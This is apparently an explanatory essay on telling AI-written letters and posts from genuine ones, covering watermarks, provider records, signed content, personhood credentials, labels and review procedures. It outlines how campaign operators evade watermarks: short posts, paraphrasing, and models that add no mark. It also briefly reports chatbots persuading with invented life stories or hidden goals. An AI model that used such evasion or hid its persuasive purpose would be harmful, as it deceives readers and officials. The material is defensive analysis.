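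A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose an AI wrote 100 of the county's 1,000 letters, and 40 of those came from a provider whose watermark the county can check. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the checker flags 32 watermarked letters and about 10 others. About 7% of the unflagged letters are still AI-written, compared with 10% of all letters before the check. If editing reduced the detection rate to 17%, about 9.5% of the unflagged letters would be AI-written.

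Campaign operators also have more reason than honest residents to avoid a watermark. In Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news outlet, an expert named Dr Thomson suspects that technically skilled users who want to hide their use of AI will edit the text or choose models without watermarks. A county that rejected every watermarked letter would then exclude letters from honest residents more reliably than letters from campaigns.

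### How a campaign can avoid a mark

Posting short texts is the easiest way to avoid watermark detection. The Zurich comments on Reddit had a median length of 226 words, or about 300 tokens, which would be long enough for the Code's requirement, but a typical social media reply is too short. Anthropic says it watermarks all text from its supported models, so a platform could still combine many short Claude posts and check them together. But it would first have to suspect that the posts were connected, and it would need a checker that accepts them as one text.

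The exemption may not apply when an operator asks for 20 comments in a single request, because the full response would be longer than 200 tokens. The model might then mark all of it, including each short comment. But once the operator has posted the comments under 20 names, anyone who checks them separately is unlikely to find the mark.

Rewriting is a more general problem because ordinary paraphrasing removes the watermark. A person can paraphrase by hand, but another language model can paraphrase thousands of posts. If that model adds its own watermark, a different provider could find it in the rewritten text. An operator who wants no watermark at all needs a model that doesn't add one.

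Models that produce unmarked text are easy to obtain. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on open-weight models. An operator can also use a provider that is outside the reach of EU law or ignores it. The EU requires companies that supply AI systems to mark their output, but this doesn't ensure that every available copy of a model produces marked text.

Watermarks should therefore catch careless operators who use mainstream chatbots and post long, unedited text. That is useful, since some operators have been careless enough to publish a chatbot's refusal messages. But the number of watermarked posts is not a reliable measure of how many campaigns there are, since it could fall because campaigns stopped or because they switched models.

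### Searching a provider's records

A provider can also recognise its model's text by comparing it with stored copies of the model's output. When someone submits a suspicious letter, the provider's software searches its records for the most similar text and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. If the software compares meanings instead of exact words, a reworded letter may still match. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing and found it effective.

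Checking provider records has two advantages over checking for a watermark. It doesn't depend on five consecutive words staying unchanged, so swapping synonyms interferes with it less. The records may also contain the user's request, whereas a watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation.

The more texts a provider stores, the more likely a human-written letter is to resemble one of them by chance. Suppose the probability that an unrelated stored text matches a given letter is one in 100 billion. The false positive rate would then be about 1% with a billion stored texts and almost 10% with ten billion. The provider could lower the rate by requiring a closer match, but it would then miss more reworded text.

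Chance matches are more likely when letters concern a local dispute. If many residents have asked a chatbot about the solar farm, the provider's records will contain the common arguments against it. A resident's two sentences about the loss of farmland could match one of the chatbot's answers even if the resident never used it. A match is more convincing when the letter is long and presents its arguments in an unusual order.

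The greatest drawback of retrieval is the risk to privacy. Dathathri and colleagues point out that it requires a provider to store and access all interactions with its model. Those may include medical questions, legal problems and private letters from people who have nothing to do with any persuasion campaign. Deleting old conversations protects these people but also removes the records needed to check a text, whereas a watermark stays in the text as long as its wording survives.

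A provider could instead store fingerprints, short codes calculated from each text. A fingerprint of the exact wording reveals little, but changing one word produces a different code. A fingerprint based on meaning can still match after rewording, but it preserves more information about what the user wrote. A draft of the EU Code allowed fingerprints or logs where watermarks and metadata were unreliable, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The final version requires a watermark on longer free-form text, so a log alone would not satisfy it.

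The county would also have to share its residents' letters with each company whose records it wanted to search. It could limit this by sending only letters that other evidence had already linked to each other, such as a batch from one internet address. The company could answer yes or no for each letter and disclose account details only through a legal process.

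## Verifying signed text and human authors

The county could let honest senders verify themselves, instead of trying to catch AI text with detectors, watermark checks and provider records. A news agency can digitally sign its articles, and a resident can prove that she is one real person without giving her name. A signature doesn't depend on writing style, so better language models don't make it easier to forge.

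### How a digital signature works

Suppose the county wants residents to be able to check that a notice about the solar farm is genuine. Its software creates two linked numbers, a private key that the county keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The software calculates a hash, a short code based on the full text of the notice, so changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. It then combines the hash with the private key to make a signature, which the county sends out with the notice.

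A resident's software calculates the hash of the notice she received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it. RSA, a common signature method, raises a number to a power, divides by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, the fixed number is 33 and the notice's hash is 4:

signature = remainder of 4⁷ ÷ 33 = 16

recovered hash = remainder of 16³ ÷ 33 = 4

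The recovered hash matches the notice's hash. If someone changes the closing date for comments, the notice's hash might become 9, but the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. A forger would need the private key to sign the altered notice. In this example, anyone could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, and nobody is known to have factored one.

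A key doesn't reveal who holds it. An operator could create 400 key pairs within minutes and sign each invented resident's letter with a different key. Someone therefore has to vouch for who owns each key. A certificate authority does this by checking the owner's identity and issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that owner.

### What a content credential records

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its content credentials record when someone made a piece of content, which tools they used, how they edited it and whether they used AI. Software that reads a credential reports what the creator's tools recorded and checks that nothing has changed since, but it doesn't examine the content for signs of AI.

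The tool signs the credential rather than the person using it. C2PA runs a programme that approves tools, and certificate authorities on its trust list issue certificates to those tools. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that, to protect privacy, the core standard doesn't attribute content to people or organisations. A valid credential can therefore leave the author unknown.

News publishers can add their identity with a second signature. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, but does not judge whether their reporting is true. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and Agence France-Presse as early participants. A publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, which few residents would pay to comment on a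 solar farm. Fitting the signing system into a newsroom usually costs more than the certificate.

If a credential fails the check, the content or the credential has changed since signing. The check doesn't show whether a forger altered a quotation or an editor corrected a typing error. A missing credential is even weaker evidence, because many websites strip credentials from files and most publishers never added them.

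A valid credential is also less reliable than the mathematics behind it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined version 2.2 of the standard and some of the software that checks credentials. Approved checkers accepted credentials signed with certificates known to be compromised, and different checkers gave different results for the same content. The standard also lets a signer leave part of a file out of the hash, which made some alterations undetectable. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' fixes in version 2.3. These faults are in the rules and software around the signature, so a county that relied on credentials would need to keep its checking software up to date.

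### Signing articles and plain text

An image file can store a credential alongside the picture. When someone copies a paragraph from a signed web page, the computer normally copies only the characters and perhaps their formatting, not the credential. The pasted paragraph then looks the same as one that nobody signed.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods that version 2.4 of the standard offers for text. A web page can carry the credential, or a link to it, in its code. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment. For plain text, which the EU's Code treats as unable to carry metadata, the software turns the credential into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the text. It uses 256 characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the character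 before them. Each one can stand for one of the 256 possible values of a byte.

These characters survive copying and pasting, but the check works only if the reader copies the whole text, because the hash covers the full article. Pasting just the last paragraph may include the characters but still fails the check, and pasting just the first paragraph leaves them out. Credentials are also long compared with a comment. One of 2,000 bytes would add about 2,000 invisible characters to a 900-character comment, and a web form with a length limit might reject it. The county should remove invisible characters before running a detector, but that also deletes the credential, so it would have to read the credential first.

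Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, add that the method breaks the rules for variation selectors in Unicode, the international standard for characters. C2PA's own specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for software that implements it.

Signing is much more common for pictures and video than for text. In July 2026, IPTC listed organisations that publicly use content credentials. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, several camera makers sign photographs, and IPTC signs the images in its own blog posts. No news organisation on the list signs the text of its articles. C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications, but that figure covers all kinds of media. A reader who doubts that a pasted article came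 from the BBC is better off looking for it on the BBC's website.

Some governments give citizens a way to sign text themselves. Estonia's national ID card, for example, lets people sign contracts online. A resident could sign a letter to a council in the same way, but the signature would reveal who she is.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who issued a text, not whether a person wrote it or whether it is honest. A publisher can sign an article that an AI wrote. Under EU law, the article may not need an AI label, because published text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

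Signatures would have helped against one of the two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, but not the other. If the education authority in Lima had signed all its emails and schools had known this, the missing signature would have revealed the fake email that the Russian group said it had sent. If the news websites that ran the Iranian group's articles had signed them, the signatures would have been valid even though the authors were invented, and readers might have trusted the articles more.

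Signatures can therefore protect the county's own notices, and statements by organisations it already knows, against impersonation. They don't help it judge 400 letters from strangers, because it has no reason to trust keys it has never seen.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

The county needs to know only whether the 400 strangers are 400 different people, not who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. One of its examples of the problem is a 2017 US Federal Communications Commission consultation on internet regulation, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments.

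An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential after checking something that software can't supply alone, such as a passport or a visit in person. In one possible design, the resident's phone creates a secret number that never leaves the phone. When she fills in the county's form, the phone combines this number with the name of the consultation to calculate a code. A second letter from her would have the same code, so the county would notice it. Other services receive different codes, and nobody can link them to the same person. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else, including which credential it is.

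Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. Having several issuers weakens the limit slightly. If the county accepted credentials from five issuers, one resident could send five letters, and a campaign of 400 letters would need at least 80 people. The credential also doesn't prove that its holder lives in the county. A resident would need to show that separately, perhaps with a second credential.

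Existing identity checks are weaker or collect more information. A website can ask for a selfie with a driving licence, but AI can fake the image, and criminals sell photographs of real people holding their passports. The website also learns who the user is. Phone numbers, email addresses and security keys reveal less, but one person can obtain many of them.

Reddit's new checks illustrate this difference. In March 2026, the company announced that it would ask accounts with signs of automated behaviour to prove that a human is behind them, though most users will never see the request. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first methods include Face ID and passkeys, which let users confirm an action by unlocking their device. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company wanted to confirm that a person is behind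 an account, "not who that person is", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). But a passkey doesn't show that each account has a different person behind it, because an operator could unlock the same phone for one account after another.

Reddit is also considering World ID, which comes closer to a one-per-person limit. World, formerly Worldcoin, issues this ID after a biometric scan by a device called the Orb. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Two years later, its foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October 2026, World launched tools for banks and for checking that a real person is behind an AI agent (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof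 of human to banking and AI agents*). These launches show that companies are interested, but not how many of their users have a World ID. British Columbia, Canada, issues a similar credential.

### What each check would do to 400 fake letters

An operator who wants 400 letters against the solar farm could invent the residents, use real residents' names without asking, or pay people to lend their credentials. The table shows how each check would affect these methods if the county required it from everyone:

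| Check | Invented residents | Real names, used without asking | Paid recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by a C2PA-approved tool | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Phone number or passkey | Adds some work | Adds some work | No effect |
| Selfie with an ID document | Works unless AI fakes the images | Works unless the operator has fake or stolen images | No effect |
| Signature with a national ID card | Blocks all 400 | Works unless the operator has stolen the cards | No effect |
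| Personhood credential | Leaves one letter | Leaves one letter | Limits each recruit to one letter |

With a personhood credential, the operator can still send one letter under any name, because the operator is a real person too. An ID card would require the operator to sign that letter with a real name.

No check stops recruits, but finding 400 of them is expensive and risky. At 20 dollars each, they would cost 8,000 dollars, whereas an AI could write the letters for very little. Any of the 400 might also tell a journalist. At the same rate, the 90,835 suspected bot responses in the British vaping consultation would have cost about 1.8 million dollars. A credential would also have worked on those responses, which were multiple-choice answers.

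The price depends on how often a recruit can use the credential. If a service sets no limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people repeatedly pass the check for accounts they then hand over to an AI. Bots already send CAPTCHA puzzles to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent. If the county accepts only one letter per credential, a recruit can sell only one, and doing so uses up her own chance to comment. Issuers can also make long-term rental harder by having credentials expire or asking holders to prove their identity again.

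None of these checks prevents a real person from pasting in AI text. That helps the resident who has a chatbot translate her objection, because the county can count her letter without asking how she wrote it. An association can also give 400 members AI-written letters to send under their own names. If the members agree with the letters, the county hears from 400 people who hold that view, much as it would with a printed form letter.

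Limiting each person to one Reddit account would have restricted the Zurich experiment but not stopped it. The researchers, who used 34 accounts between them, could still have posted AI-written comments, but their invented life stories would have been concentrated in a few posting histories, where they were more likely to contradict one another. The limit would have done little against the Russian operation in Latin America, because its recruits were real people.

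### Objections to proof of personhood

Privacy campaigners already object to the identity checks that websites use. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* criticised platforms in February 2026 for sending users to Persona, a company that carries out biometric age checks. The group warned that people in Britain may have to submit face scans to use core internet services. Adler and colleagues share part of this concern, and argue that without a private alternative, institutions overwhelmed by bots may turn to systems that link everything people do online to their legal identity.

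Nobody can trace the proposed credential, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. But a website can still recognise people by their browser or track them in other ways, and a dishonest website could ask for a passport photograph by pretending to renew a credential. A resident who uses the credential when writing to the county might also be identified by details in the letter, such as the view from their window.

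Credentials could also exclude people. Around 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use other evidence, such as biometrics or confirmation by people who already hold credentials, and that a well-designed system could help people now shut out of services that demand ID. They also recommend making the credential optional for a website's basic functions. In a consultation, the basic function is commenting, so the county would have to accept comments without a credential, and a campaign could submit those too.

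For dissidents, believing they are anonymous matters as much as the cryptography. Someone who fears the government may stay silent if that government issued her credential, even if it can't trace her. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics to make their posts seem less credible. Several issuers help only if critics can get a credential from one their government doesn't control.

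Issuers could also create credentials for people who don't exist, which would be especially useful to a government that runs influence campaigns. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published software and storing as little personal data as possible. But an audit can't do much if the government controls the auditor, so each website would need to decide which issuers to trust.

A one-per-person limit also makes a platform's mistakes more serious. Today, a user whom a detector wrongly flags can often open a new account, but she couldn't if the platform barred her credential. Adler and colleagues note that stricter enforcement could hurt innocent users, and ask platforms to make their rules easy to find and understand.

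The paper's authors include DiResta and employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed World ID, and one of that company's employees contributed ideas to the paper. The authors say they don't endorse World ID or any other system. They also disagree about whether to use government documents, biometrics or personal contacts as proof, so the paper supports the general idea better than any particular product.

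### When unsigned text becomes suspect

How much a missing credential tells the county depends on how many honest people have one. Suppose it receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them from a campaign that can't obtain any credentials. The table shows the campaign's share of the letters that arrive without one:

| Genuine letters with a credential | Genuine letters without one | Campaign's share of letters without one |
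|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 891 | 10% |
| 10% | 810 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

At 10% adoption, the county can infer almost nothing from a missing credential. At 90%, a letter without one is more likely than not to come from the campaign, but 90 residents also send letters without one. They probably include many people who have no ID, struggle with the technology or distrust the issuer. At 99%, only nine residents lack a credential, and the county would have good statistical grounds to doubt every one of them.

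This pressure can build even when credentials are voluntary. Adler and colleagues cite a result from economics, in which honest parties who can easily prove their honesty do so, until anyone who offers no proof looks suspicious. They apply it to AI agents, but also warn that if people choose not to verify themselves, others may discount their posts or even label them disinformation. IPTC views the same process more favourably for media, and hopes that a missing content credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy.

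The economic argument works only if every honest person can get a credential at little cost. If some can't, readers will wrongly treat their lack of one as a sign of dishonesty. Text signing is so rare in 2026 that an unsigned letter is normal. Keeping credentials voluntary protects people without them only as long as plenty of others also go without.

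## Deciding what to do with flagged text

Most honest letters will still arrive unsigned for some time, so the county needs to decide what to do when a detector flags one. The mildest response is to count the flag towards an estimate of how much AI text the county receives. The county could also send the letter to a reviewer, or delay showing it to the public, as a platform does when it slows a post's spread. More severe responses are to label the letter as AI-written, require the sender to verify herself, or remove the letter.

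### When acting does more good than harm

Call the benefit of a right action *B* and the cost of a wrong one *C*. If a share *p* of the flags is right, acting on a flag gains *p* × *B* on average and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is larger when:

precision > C ÷ (B + C)

If wrongly removing a resident's letter does nine times as much harm as removing a campaign letter does good, precision must exceed 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. In other words, the county accepts at most one wrongful removal for every nine rightful ones. If a needless review costs a twentieth of what a right one gains, a precision of 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8%, is enough. The table adds invented costs for the other responses:

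| Response | Cost of a wrong action, compared with the benefit of a right one | Precision needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count | Almost nothing | Close to 0% |
| Send to a reviewer | One twentieth | 4.8% |
| Slow the spread | Half | 33% |
| Label | Equal | 50% |
| Demand verification | Twice | 67% |
| Remove | Nine times | 90% |

On the platform with 100 million posts a day, 8.3% of flags were correct when campaigns were the only source of AI text. That justifies reviewing a flagged post but nothing harsher. With 20 million harmless AI posts included, only 0.5% of flags were correct, even with a much better detector. Even a review is then unjustified, unless reviewing a correctly flagged post does about 200 times as much good as a needless review does harm.

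The relevant precision figure depends on the reason for acting. Only 0.5% of those flagged texts came from a campaign, but 99.96% were written by AI. A forum that bans all AI text, however harmless, could use the higher figure to justify removal, but a platform that lets people write with chatbots could not.

Flags just above the detector's threshold can also be less reliable than the average flag. If 90% of all flags are correct but only 55% of those just above the threshold are, the county shouldn't remove the borderline letters.

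Passing the test shows only that a response is better than doing nothing. Suppose removing a post gains 10 points if the flag is correct and loses 90 if it is wrong, while slowing the post's spread gains 8 or loses 4. At a precision of 92%, removal gains an average of 2 points per post, and slowing the spread gains about 7. Removal becomes the better choice only when precision is above about 98%.

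Removing a single post probably does little to protect people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had a small effect, comparable to that of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity, and one post probably has less. In a consultation, 400 fake letters could do more damage, because they misrepresent how many residents care.

### Whether labels protect readers

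A label leaves the text in place and lets readers judge it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels also make readers harder to persuade. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated the policy again. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a label saying that an expert AI model had generated the message, a label saying that a human policy expert had written it, or no label.

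The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label may therefore have reduced the messages' influence slightly, but probably by no more than a fifth. People noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed it.

Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 journal version that calling the AI an expert may have affected the result. The messages were also factual arguments about little-discussed policies. A label might do more to weaken an invented life story like those in the Zurich experiment.

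*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar pattern among 3,861 British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

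Other studies had different results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, cites work in which an AI label did make messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label. People can judge an argument less persuasive and still be persuaded by it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Labels can also backfire. The Debrief reports a study in which they made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

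Readers may respond more to learning a message's purpose than to learning who wrote it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal.

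Almost everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, so they learned little from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that labels might work differently in a social media feed, where readers often don't know who wrote a post. But a detector could supply only the weaker of their two disclosures, that an AI wrote the text. A platform needs evidence about the operator to disclose a post's purpose.

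A general warning doesn't require detection. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect. A platform could show such a warning to everyone without accusing anybody.

### The cost of wrong and missing labels

Wrongly labeling a person's writing as AI-generated harms an honest writer. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of a headline's accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. The drop occurred whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labeling a headline "false" had an effect more than three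 times as large.

In the second experiment, people assumed an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only improved the wording, the label no longer made people sceptical. A resident who polished her letter with a chatbot would therefore be better off with a label that explained this. But current detectors can't reliably tell light editing from full AI authorship, so an automatic label would often mislead readers.

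Labelling some posts can also affect how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts with images, six of which were AI-made. For two of the three groups, they labelled three of the AI images. Labels lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. In another study of images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labelling made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made pictures.

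The evidence for text is weaker. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. If the German figures applied to text, labelling would reduce the average credibility of a campaign's posts only if the detector caught more than a sixth of them. An operator with a well-disguised model could keep detection below that rate and gain from the labels on everyone else's posts.

### The EU labelling duty on publishers

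Publishers can label AI text without a detector, because they know how they produced it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. AI providers have a separate duty to add marks that software can read. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets public interest broadly. One of its examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

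Publishers don't have to label a text if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. If an AI changes the substance after the review, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

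Publishers that sign the EU's voluntary Code must document how they organise these reviews but need not document each one, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). An outsider may therefore struggle to find out whether anyone properly checked a particular article.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the labelling duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. A resident can have a chatbot write her objection to the solar farm without labelling it. Platforms that only host other people's text generally don't have to label it either, according to Garina's description of the draft guidelines.

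A professional campaign would normally have to label its text, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. An operator who invents 400 residents is unlikely to comply, but the labeling rule may give authorities a way to punish operators exposed by other evidence. Anyone affected can file a complaint, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026).

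The exception also leaves room for deception. If the editors who published the Iranian group's articles had checked the facts and taken responsibility, the articles wouldn't have needed an AI label, even though their authors didn't exist.

The rules go further for AI agents that talk to people directly. They must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This is closer to the disclosure that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

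### Reviewers and appeals

Rereading a flagged post rarely reveals who wrote it, so reviewers need evidence that the detector didn't use, such as login records or a reply from the sender.

A flag should never settle a case by itself, because at a precision of 8.3% there are about 11 wrong flags for every right one. The platform wants nine correct removals for every wrong one, so it needs further evidence that is about 11 × 9, or roughly 100, times as common among flagged campaign posts as among other flagged posts. If only 0.5% of the posts were from the campaign, that evidence would have to be about 1,800 times as common.

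Workload is another limit. At 8.3% precision, the detector flags 1.09 million posts a day. If a reviewer spends a minute on each and works 400 minutes a day, the platform needs about 2,700 reviewers. At 0.5% precision, it flags 18.1 million posts a day, which would take about 45,000 reviewers.

Reviewing whole accounts is more practical. In the earlier example with a million accounts, the five-flag rule picked out about 1,146, which 29 reviewers could check in a day at ten minutes each. If the detector kept flagging the same people because of their writing style, the rule would pick out about 21,000 accounts, and checking them in a day would take 525 reviewers.

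Some mistakes will get past the reviewers, so people need a way to appeal. EU law already requires the largest platforms to notify media outlets before removing their content, explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)*. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that these protections also cover AI-generated content if the outlet has human review or editorial control. A platform could offer all its users the same notice and chance to reply, and slow a suspicious post's spread while it waits for the reply.

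Whoever reviews an appeal should ask whether the user is a real person who holds the opinion she posted, and shouldn't require her to prove that she wrote every word herself. Few people keep drafts, and she may have been allowed to use a chatbot. The reviewer should have taken no part in the original decision, and shouldn't just run the same detector again.

The number of successful appeals can be much lower than the number of wrongful removals. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and users appeal only 50 of those removals, appeals will uncover at most 50 of the mistakes. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of removals that nobody challenged.

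### A combined procedure for a platform

A platform could use all these signals in the following order:

1. Set the detector's threshold on old posts, checking each group of writers and each range of lengths separately. Run the detector on a random sample of new posts to estimate how much AI text there is, without acting against anyone.
2. Look for accounts that share devices, login patterns or unusual claims, whether or not an AI wrote their posts. Then add the detector's results for each account, and any watermarks.
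3. Send the most suspicious groups to reviewers and slow the spread of their posts for a limited time.
4. Ask these accounts to show that different people run them, and offer several ways to do so.
5. Remove an account only if a reviewer finds strong evidence of a false identity or hidden coordination. Explain the decision and allow an appeal.

The value of each signal depends on how much more often it occurs in campaigns than elsewhere. Suppose 0.1% of posts belong to campaigns, and the detector flags 90% of those and 18% of all others, which are mostly harmless AI text. Half of campaign posts, but only one in 1,000 others, come from accounts that share a device with several accounts making the same claim. When the platform asks for verification, the accounts behind 95% of campaign posts and 20% of other posts fail. If these signals are independent, the results are:

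| Evidence about a post | Chance that it belongs to a campaign |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.1% |
| Detector flag | 0.5% |
| Shared device | 33% |
| Shared device and detector flag | 71% |
| Shared device and failed verification | 70% |
| All three | 92% |

The detector is nearly useless alone, but here it raises the final figure from 70% to 92%, which would pass the 90% test for removal. With the points used earlier, though, slowing the spread would still do more good, so the platform should keep doing that while a reviewer looks for better evidence, such as confirmation from an AI provider that one customer had requested all the posts.

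In practice, several signals can be wrong about the same honest people. A family of recent immigrants might share a tablet, translate their posts with a chatbot and lack the documents needed for verification. Suppose the detector flags 60% of posts from honest accounts that share a device in this way, and half of those accounts fail verification. The final figure drops from 92% to 59%, which is too low to justify even demanding verification under the invented costs.

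A skilled operator can also defeat several signals at once. A privately fine-tuned model leaves no provider records or watermark, and its text may also evade the detector. Real people recruited to use their own phones pass both the device check and the verification.

### A combined procedure for a public consultation

The county has little account evidence, but it can contact people and can consider an argument without knowing how many residents support it. Before the consultation opens, it should ask for contact details, offer an optional personhood credential, and announce that people may use AI to write their letters.

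The county can group the letters it receives by arrival time, internet address and similarity of argument. A detector run on each group can then suggest whether AI wrote much of it. A watermark would be stronger evidence, but the county would need access to a checker. Companies that sign the EU Code must make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027, after which the county would not have to try each of those checkers separately.

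None of this shows whether the senders exist. To check, the county could write to 30 people chosen at random from a suspicious group of 400, and 30 chosen at random from the remaining senders, asking whether they sent the letter and agree with it. If 24 of the ordinary senders confirm and none of the suspicious ones do, the difference is far too large to be chance. But at 95% confidence, as many as 38 people in the suspicious group might still confirm if asked, so the county should write to everyone in the group before leaving any of them out of its headcount.

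Officials should read every distinct argument, including those in letters that nobody confirmed. They should publish the headcount with and without the unconfirmed letters, explain how they separated them, and let the senders object before the count is final. They should also let an independent researcher inspect the records under privacy safeguards. The health department did not allow this after the British vaping consultation.

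A residents' association whose members send similar chatbot-written letters on the same evening would set off nearly every warning in this procedure. Only the members' replies would show that they are real people who agree with what they sent, and some may not reply. If an operator pays 400 real residents to send letters and confirm them, the replies will look just as genuine.
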